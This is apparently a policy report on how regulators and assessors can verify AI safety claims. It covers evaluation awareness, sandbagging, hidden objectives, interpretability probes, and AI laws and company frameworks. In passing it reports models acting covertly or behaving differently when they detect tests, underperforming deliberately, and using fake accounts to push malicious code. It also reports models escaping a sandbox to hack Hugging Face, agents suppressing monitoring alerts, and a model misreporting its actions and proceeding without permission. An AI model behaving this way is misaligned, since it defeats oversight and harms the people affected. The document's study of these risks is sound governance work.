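All four comparisons point the same way. The last two rows come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a benchmark labelled as one would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate on this task by a factor of about five.

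But none of these models stopped misbehaving altogether. If o3 still acts covertly in 13% of the runs in which its reasoning mentions a test, a few dozen runs will almost certainly expose it. The effective value of r for these models is therefore well below 0.9, and tests remain useful. The 4.6% applies to a model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and such a model would not show up in this kind of table.

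Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse in tests than it is in real use. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an OpenAI study of "metagaming", roughly a model's reasoning about how others will judge it. Models that did more metagaming followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

A model can be aware that it is being tested without showing it in its written reasoning. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic read the internal states of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it found signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge use internal readings to rate whether awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice in each test transcript. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to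 36% for three earlier models. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had not reported whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a regulator needs that information to correct a test score.

AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in their tests, but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo Research found so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's aims without substantial further experiments, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

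### Abilities that a model does not show

The claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon is also a claim of absence. If the model fails such a task in a test, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked badly, or the model may have done worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can prompt or train language models to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on other tests.

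When a model may be sandbagging, assessors can try to draw out the ability directly, which they can't do with a hidden aim. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Assessors therefore have a much stronger test if the developer lets them train a copy of the model, rather than only ask it questions. The result is still behavioural evidence, since it comes from what the retrained copy does.

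Assessors can also read the reasoning that models write before they answer. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from this reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute worries that competition may push developers towards designs that no longer produce readable reasoning, and assessors would then lose this evidence.

### Fragile assurance

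Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, think that laws and official guidelines now ask for more than behavioural tests can show. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from the result to the claim. A fragile claim may be true, but they object that people treat it as better supported than it is.

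Seth and Sankarapu divide claims as follows:

| Claim about a model | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is internal evidence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias and its sensitivity to changed inputs stay within set limits | Yes | No |
| It has a certain ability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

The first row is a claim about tested conditions, provided the limits apply to inputs like those in the test. The second needs only one clear success as evidence. The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks an ability, but elsewhere the paper includes limits on catastrophic abilities among the claims that testing cannot verify.

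If "enough" means proof, Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests are not enough. But regulators rarely get proof of anything, and passing a test that the model cannot recognise can lower the estimated risk of hidden aims from 5% to 0.5%. An assessor who could show that r was low would have fairly good behavioural evidence that the model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu partly allow for this, saying they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.

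They also respond to the comparison with aircraft and medical devices, which regulators approve on imperfect evidence. That approval works partly because engineers know the main ways such products fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits. AISI similarly acknowledges that its own alignment tests cover only a small number of scenarios (UK AISI).

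### Three ways of looking inside

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence along with ordinary test results. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons.

**A linear probe** is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers run the model on examples that people have already labelled, such as requests for dangerous help and harmless ones, and record the activations x. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that

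probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes out high for one group and low for the other. If the formula also works on new examples, the activations contain information that separates the two groups.

**Activation patching** tests whether part of a model affects its behaviour. Researchers run the model on one input and save the activations at a chosen place. They then run it on a second input, swap in the saved activations at the same place, and see whether the answer changes. If inserting activations from a harmless request makes the model answer a dangerous one, that part of the network probably contributes to refusing. In the pilot, the developer would identify components that sharply reduce refusals when disabled.

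In **a before-and-after-training comparison**, the developer looks for the same probe signal or components in the version of the model from before safety training. If they appear only afterwards, that is evidence that the training produced the refusals.

The verifier sets non-negotiable minimum results in advance. The probe needs an AUC of at least 0.95, disabling the components must lower refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison must show a positive change. The verifier then repeats each analysis on sealed hardware that protects the developer's weights, within a fixed budget such as one day on a single high-end chip, and publishes the outcome even if it is a failure.

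The figure of 0.95 is based on a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes to recognise deceptive replies from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

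An AUC of 0.95 is a weaker standard than those detection rates suggest. If a probe's scores for honest and deceptive replies follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of exactly 0.95 means it catches only about half of the deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate.

Even the better probes would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million replies, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. The developer could use the probe to choose which replies to examine, but not to decide that a model is deceptive.

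Seth and Sankarapu cite a study only for the probe's threshold, and their threshold for disabling components could be easy to meet. If a model refuses 96% of dangerous requests, and this rate varies between batches with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a drop to 93% would meet the threshold. Few people would conclude from such a drop that the developer had found the source of the refusals.

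A bigger problem is that the pilot does not address hidden aims. It accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses these requests", and behavioural tests already measure refusals quite well. The internal evidence would help explain the refusals, and so give some support to the claim that the model will also refuse unfamiliar requests. To support the claim that a model has no hidden objective, a verifier would need examples of models with hidden objectives to fit a probe to.

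In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Seth and Sankarapu count this as a success for interpretability, but the three successful teams also had the training data, and some of their methods relied on it. The exercise therefore shows that deeper access helps, but not how much of the help came from reading the model's internals.

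### Understanding is not authorisation

Konrad and colleagues object to making internal explanations the condition for approval. They accept that knowing how a system works can be relevant to whether people should use it, which they call the open-box principle. They call treating that knowledge as decisive the "open-box fallacy". An explanation is unnecessary if people can check the outputs independently, and it is insufficient because a system that everyone understands can still lack monitoring, someone accountable for it or a way for people to appeal.

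Konrad and colleagues mainly compare AI systems with human experts. A medical board licenses a surgeon based on exams, supervised practice and later results, without a theory of the surgeon's brain, and can withdraw the licence. They also argue that approval should cover a particular use, because a model's skill varies sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better than those without it on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one complex task.

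The comparison with surgeons works less well for hidden aims. A board knows much about human motives before it meets a particular surgeon, and a surgeon who wants to do harm would have to hide it from colleagues and patients for years, whereas a model may only have to behave well on a test that looks different from real use. Konrad and colleagues concede much of this, agreeing that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective. They call such evidence necessary where it is the "uniquely reliable signal", but reject requiring it for every use.

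Limiting what a system can do can also make it less important to show that it has no hidden aims. If software can only return a risk score for a mammogram, a hidden aim could cause little harm that checking the scores would miss. An AI agent with access to a company's email and bank account has many more ways to cause harm undetected. A regulator could reasonably approve the mammogram software without asking about its aims, but refuse to approve the agent on the same terms.

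### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues cite a 53-point gap between the hazards a model represents internally and those it flags in its outputs, as evidence that understanding does not bring control. The figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 descriptions of patients. Three doctors had labelled 144 of these as hazardous, for example because a patient described an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. The model's written answers flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. The 53-point gap is the difference between these two percentages.

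But the 45.1% is a sensitivity and the 98.2% is an AUC, so they are not directly comparable. The written answers also cleared 84.4% of the harmless cases, which is their specificity. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here about 65%. The gap in AUC is therefore about 33 points, which is still large.

The way Basu and colleagues assembled the cases may also have inflated the probe's score. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, 132 of them hazardous. The other 200 were real messages from patients, 188 of them harmless. A probe that only detected which set a case came from would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the harmless cases, for an AUC of about 83%. Some of the probe's 98.2% may therefore reflect writing style. The written answers may have been slightly better than their score, because software searched them for a fixed list of urgent words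 and could have missed warnings worded differently.

The researchers then tried to use the internal information to correct the model's mistakes. They used a second model, Steerling-8B, for the method that adjusts medical concepts directly.

| Method | Missed hazards it corrected | Correct warnings it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
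| Adjusting random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplifying features found by a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits activations into simpler parts | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Pushing activations towards those of cases the model got right | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method did clearly more good than harm, and it left three-quarters of the errors in place. This supports Konrad and colleagues on whether developers can repair a model by adjusting its internals. The evidence is limited because the test used small models and a sparse autoencoder that the researchers trained on the same 400 cases.

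A regulator does not have to repair the model, because it can refuse approval, restrict the use or demand changes. To do so, it needs to know that something is wrong, and in this study the internal readings revealed hazards that were missing from the model's answers. The study therefore supports Seth and Sankarapu's claim about detecting problems more strongly than it supports Konrad and colleagues' claim about approval. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability by whether it enables concrete decisions outside the research field. Refusing a licence would meet that standard if the internal reading behind the refusal were reliable.

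### Can people misread or game internal evidence?

A probe of a model's internal activity finds whatever separates the examples its makers chose, which may not be the property they had in mind. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, warns that surface features such as digits, units and length partly track the right answer by design. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers can also misread a model by mislabelling part of its network, as in the example that gives a 2026 paper by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt its title, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*.

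Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal, since standardised internal evidence could be just as fragile as the tests. They answer that the three methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one result. As with pairs of toxicity models, that holds only if the three do not share a weakness, such as relying on the same unrepresentative examples.

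The main difficulty in detecting hidden aims is the lack of suitable examples. Researchers have models they told or trained to deceive, but no confirmed collection of models that developed hidden aims by accident. A probe that works on the deliberately deceptive models may miss accidental hidden aims, much as a toxicity model can wrongly rate a chemical as safe because the chemical's dangerous fragment never occurred in the training data. Looking inside thus replaces an inference from the absence of evidence with an extrapolation from deliberately deceptive models to those produced by ordinary training.

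An internal check can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a 4.6% chance of a hidden aim remained after a clean set of tests. Suppose an internal check also finds nothing, and that its detection rate for real hidden aims doesn't depend on whether the model recognised the tests. If that rate is 50%, the chance of a hidden aim falls to about 2.3%. If it is 95%, the chance falls to about 0.24%. Nobody yet knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, and the real rate could be much lower than 50%.

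Developers are under pressure to pass, so a company could train its model until the required probe gives a good reading, even if that reading has little to do with how the model behaves in use. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk. A verifier can reduce it by keeping its test examples secret and forbidding the developer to train against the probe. Apollo Research believes that internal signals are harder to suppress through training than visible behaviour, but gives no measurements. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken explanations among the main risks of interpretability, along with malicious use of its findings.

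Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by using internal access to weaken the model's signal that it is in a test, rather than to search for a hidden aim, and then running ordinary behavioural tests. They need to identify only that one signal, and they have plenty of genuine examples of it. In the formula, weakening the signal lowers r, the change that would help most in the example. Anthropic used this method with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. However, the tests are run on an altered model, so some of the extra misbehaviour may come from the alteration itself.

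### Who gets to look

Outside assessors usually cannot use these methods. Developers voluntarily let organisations such as AISI and Apollo Research test models before release, but Seth and Sankarapu describe the resulting evidence as overwhelmingly behavioural. Probes and patching require access to the model's activations. Comparing the model before and after safety training also requires the earlier version, which companies are reluctant to share with anyone.

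Apollo Research asks for access to:

- the model's full written reasoning
- versions with weaker safety training, and the means to train the model further
- activations, by default whenever an assessor has grounds to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging
- any method the developer itself uses to weaken the model's awareness of tests.

It adds a general rule that outside assessors should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the assessors don't need it. Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this rule, but the reasoning is sound. A regulator can hardly treat an outside report as a check on the developer's findings if the developer's testers had better tools.

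The companies' objections also have some merit. Stolen weights would give a competitor or a hostile government the whole model, and a method that locates the source of a model's refusals could help someone remove them. Seth and Sankarapu want verifiers to work inside sealed hardware for this reason. They consider this practical today for probes and smaller-scale patching on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Sealed hardware is not yet good enough for full patching on models with more than about 400 billion weights, so the method is least available for the most capable models.

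Another arrangement is embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific safety claims (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The evaluators can see far more this way, and the weights stay with the developer. But the evaluators need the developer's permission, and a developer that dislikes their questions can choose not to have them back.

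## What do current AI laws and frontier-model rules accept as proof?

A law could require developers to allow outside access, but most current laws don't. They accept the developer's own tests and documents, and they seldom state what result is good enough. The laws differ mainly in who has to act, and on what grounds, when the evidence is unclear.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must show that the system meets the requirements.

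Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 9 the provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it has chosen beforehand to suit the system's purpose. The Act sets no figures, so a worse product can pass its test while a better one fails. Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications. One sets a target of 75% agreement with experienced recruiters and passes with 78%. The other sets a target of 90% and fails with 88%. An authority could still object that 75% was too low to be appropriate, but it would have to argue this without a minimum set by the Act. El Filali and Bedar find the same gap in Article 17, which requires a quality management system and so implies regular evaluation, but leaves providers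 to work out what an evaluation should consist of.

For most stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, compiling a technical file and signing a declaration. An outside body must check some biometric systems, and AI inside a medical device goes through the same check as the device. If a system falls short, national authorities can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

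Under the EU AI Act, an outside body that assesses a high-risk system may ask for the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways to verify compliance. Article 14 comes closest to requiring an explanation, since the people who oversee a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. A heat map that highlights parts of an image could satisfy the article without showing how the system reached its answer.

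The missing detail should come from harmonised standards, technical standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, largely why the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers quality management. A standard of that kind can set out how a company should organise its testing, but somebody would still have to decide whether 75% is enough for the hiring software in the example.

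### General-purpose models in the European Union

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also demand access to a model and order a company to withdraw it.

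Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a framework that divides risks into tiers, then tests each model for risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories are expected to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. The developer reports the results to the Commission's AI Office before release. But the developer defines the tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the Commission judges the developer's argument against the developer's own criteria.

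OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how its practices match the Code and California's law, while its older Preparedness Framework still defines the company's own approach. OpenAI says the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. This is reasonable if the internal rules are stricter, but an outsider who reads only the *Frontier Governance Framework* cannot tell which rules decided a release.

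The reference to "standardised protocols and tools" also assumes that such tools exist. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the model capabilities that concern the AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage dealt with a model's tendency to make things up and 31% with the reliability of its performance. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Companies and institutes run private tests for these abilities, but regulators have no common benchmark for comparing the results.

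Existing benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can also mislead. One review that Caban cites found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A regulator who saw a score of 50% on those tasks would need to know that doing nothing scores 38%, just as a toxicity regulator needs to know the score of a model that always answers "negative".

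### What California kept and what it dropped

California's first attempt at a frontier-model law, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and set up a working group. The result was SB 53, which the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models.

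California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new frontier model before release, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

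The company therefore has to prove that it disclosed its assessment and followed its own plan, but not that the model is safe. Suppose a developer finds that a model gives moderate help to would-be hackers, and its published framework allows release at that level. It can report the finding, release the model and comply with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable. Seth and Sankarapu describe SB 53 as keeping the claims about catastrophic risk while dropping the means of verifying them. They are right that it dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement, but wrong that it dropped civil penalties, since it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

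California has since used older laws against a developer. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

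In such a case the state has to prove its allegations, and it can do so only after something has gone wrong. Published reports make the allegations easier to prove. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Disclosure rules without a pass mark can therefore still produce useful evidence, although companies may write less candid reports if they expect them to be used against them in court.

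### Comparing 21 sets of rules

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure how far such rules go beyond what anyone outside a company can check. They estimated how much access to a model is needed to obtain the evidence called for in each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Their scale runs from asking the model questions, through reading documents about it, to examining its weights. They compared these estimates with the access that evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

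| Rating | What it means | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Evaluators can check some of the claims routinely | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | Evaluators could check the claims in part, with special arrangements for access | 16 | Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Red | Checking would take access that evaluators do not have | 3 | The EU's high-risk rules, SB 53, SB 1047 |
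| No rating | | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

Seth and Sankarapu's text mentions four red entries, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice. More importantly, the ratings depend on how the reader interprets each law. In their table, SB 53 and Article 55 presuppose the same access, to questions and documents, but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. SB 53 is red because they read it as requiring developers to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. The law asks for an assessment of catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Someone who reads it as a disclosure law would find a much smaller gap, since anybody can check whether a company published its report.

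Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly a judgement and that reviewers may disagree about borderline cases. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Changing the ratings of five contested entries did not alter their main finding that no set of rules asks only for things that outside evaluators can check. That finding was almost inevitable, because they count any rule that touches on hidden aims as having a gap, and tests alone cannot rule out hidden aims.

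The Singapore entry is more informative because AI Verify calls for test results on defined properties, such as bias and robustness, and an outsider can repeat those tests. Seth and Sankarapu want other laws to separate claims about testable properties from claims about hidden ones, and to require different evidence for each. A legislature could adopt that recommendation without accepting their ratings.

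### Three American proposals

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In October, Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The plan consists of principles rather than legal text.

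| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations with a government licence | Evaluators on a government register, whom the developer may pay | Government agencies or licensed outside organisations |
| Grounds for stopping a model | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Unacceptable risk, or abilities above a set threshold without matching progress on safety |
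| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The regulator |
| State laws on frontier safety | Federal rules would replace those of California, New York and Illinois | Federal rules would override some | States could go further |

The details of the FRONTIER Act come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft bill, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the November plan.

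Suppose evaluators estimate a 3% chance that, within a year, a new model will help somebody cause more than $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is at least $30 million, and the estimate is uncertain because the testers may not have found everything the model can do. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that this counts as an imminent risk, and the judge could easily disagree. Under Amodei's plan, a regulator could call 3% unacceptable and stop the release, the training run or the company's internal use of the model. Under SB 53, the company would publish its assessment and decide for itself whether to go ahead. Evidence about rare disasters will usually be this unclear, so the burden of proof may matter more than the choice of tests.

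The draft bill puts that burden on the party that knows least about the model. The developer picks the evaluator but may not tie its payment to the result. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi points out that this evaluator is probably the government's only source of information inside the company. The evaluator must report an imminent risk within 72 hours, which makes a bad finding hard to hide, but the developer can still hire the most lenient evaluator on the register. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company was still considering how to prevent such "evaluator shopping".

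Cimino defended going to court, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He compared it to emergency orders on workplace safety, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. thezvi wants the government to halt the model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. Washington has already acted without a formal procedure. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reports. That episode supports both sides, because it shows that officials may use such a power abruptly and that a company can survive a short halt. A temporary order with a quick appeal to a judge would limit the damage from halting a model wrongly or too late.

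The thresholds have also drawn criticism. Cimino explained that Anthropic took them from California law, where they determine what a company must assess and disclose. The draft bill uses them to limit when the government may step in, which is a much more consequential use. The law firm Baker Botts writes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. The bill covers future risk, so the Hugging Face attack could still serve as evidence, but the government would have to show that the next one could be vastly worse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

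Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for holding developers and their verifiers to one standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence. But it wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent. Without that power, a company could carry on for some time after a verifier found its precautions inadequate.

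Amodei's plan would apply earlier, requiring developers to assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release. Each company would have to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, so that people have time to study it. But the plan leaves a qualified agency to set the capability thresholds, so it also leaves open how good is good enough.

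Critics disagree about whether the plan is too strong or too weak. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that nobody would check the regulator and that the largest companies would write the rules. The plan partly meets this objection by sparing smaller companies, but a small company that grew would face rules shaped by its older rivals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar argued that slowing development is not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

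In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that a determined company could not game. As a warning, he cites Anthropic, which wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy of its own. He adds that the major laboratories already test their models, so requiring tests would change little unless bad results had consequences. He also thinks companies that promised evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

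None of the three is close to becoming law. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs in the Congress elected in November. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

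### What companies require of themselves

Until then, companies in the United States mostly decide for themselves whether to release their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages. In research, the company trains and tests models in closed environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work, and in external deployment, the public uses them. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, as Waymo did for its cars.

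The reviewers ask whether all the protections together are adequate for that model at that stage. Early on, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. As the model gains more access, the company depends more on its good behaviour. Behavioural tests therefore matter most at release, when a mistake would affect the most people.

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The published rules do not give outsiders a veto at any stage.

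This kind of review can still stop a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had done worse than its predecessor in tests, being less honest with users about what it had done and sometimes continuing a task without asking permission, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

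Behavioural tests were enough here because they found a fault. OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, which will be harder to decide on. If a later version passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the training may have removed the fault or only taught the model to avoid showing it in those tests. New tests that played no part in the training would help to tell which happened, as external validation does for toxicity models.

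Anthropic has also held back models without citing a particular test result. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Diario TI, he describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

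Outside evaluators now see more of this process than they did in the period Seth and Sankarapu studied. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, the four firms' staff can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, which could produce the mechanistic evidence that most outside reports lack.

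OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The evaluators will publish findings, but OpenAI has not said that a bad report would block a release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. If the body sets pass marks, they may be the first to apply across several frontier developers, and the companies that must meet them will have helped choose them.

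## Which acceptance rules suit AI certification, and where do they stop working?

A standards body setting pass marks for AI could borrow most of its rules from toxicology and medicine, where regulators have already seen many of the ways a good test result can mislead. Those rules work well for software with one narrow job, but much less well for an AI agent that people can ask to do almost anything.

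### Eight rules

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The developer states one claim and one context of use | People rely on a good score for a decision that nobody tested |
| The developer freezes the version, and agrees with the regulator which changes need a new test | The public gets a different system from the one that passed |
| Outside a stated domain, the system must refuse or hand the case to a person | The system gives confident answers about cases unlike any in the test |
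| An independent body holds a secret set of test cases | The developer trains on the answers or picks easy cases |
| The regulator fixes the pass marks beforehand, allowing for the reference test's own errors | Someone moves the mark after seeing the results, or sets one that the reference test is too inaccurate to check |
| A second, different method checks the result, and the more cautious answer wins if they disagree | One method's blind spot goes unnoticed |
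| Graver harm requires a lower error rate, and so more test cases | A good average hides rare but severe mistakes |
| Monitoring has preset triggers for withdrawal | Performance declines while people argue about whether it is bad enough to act |

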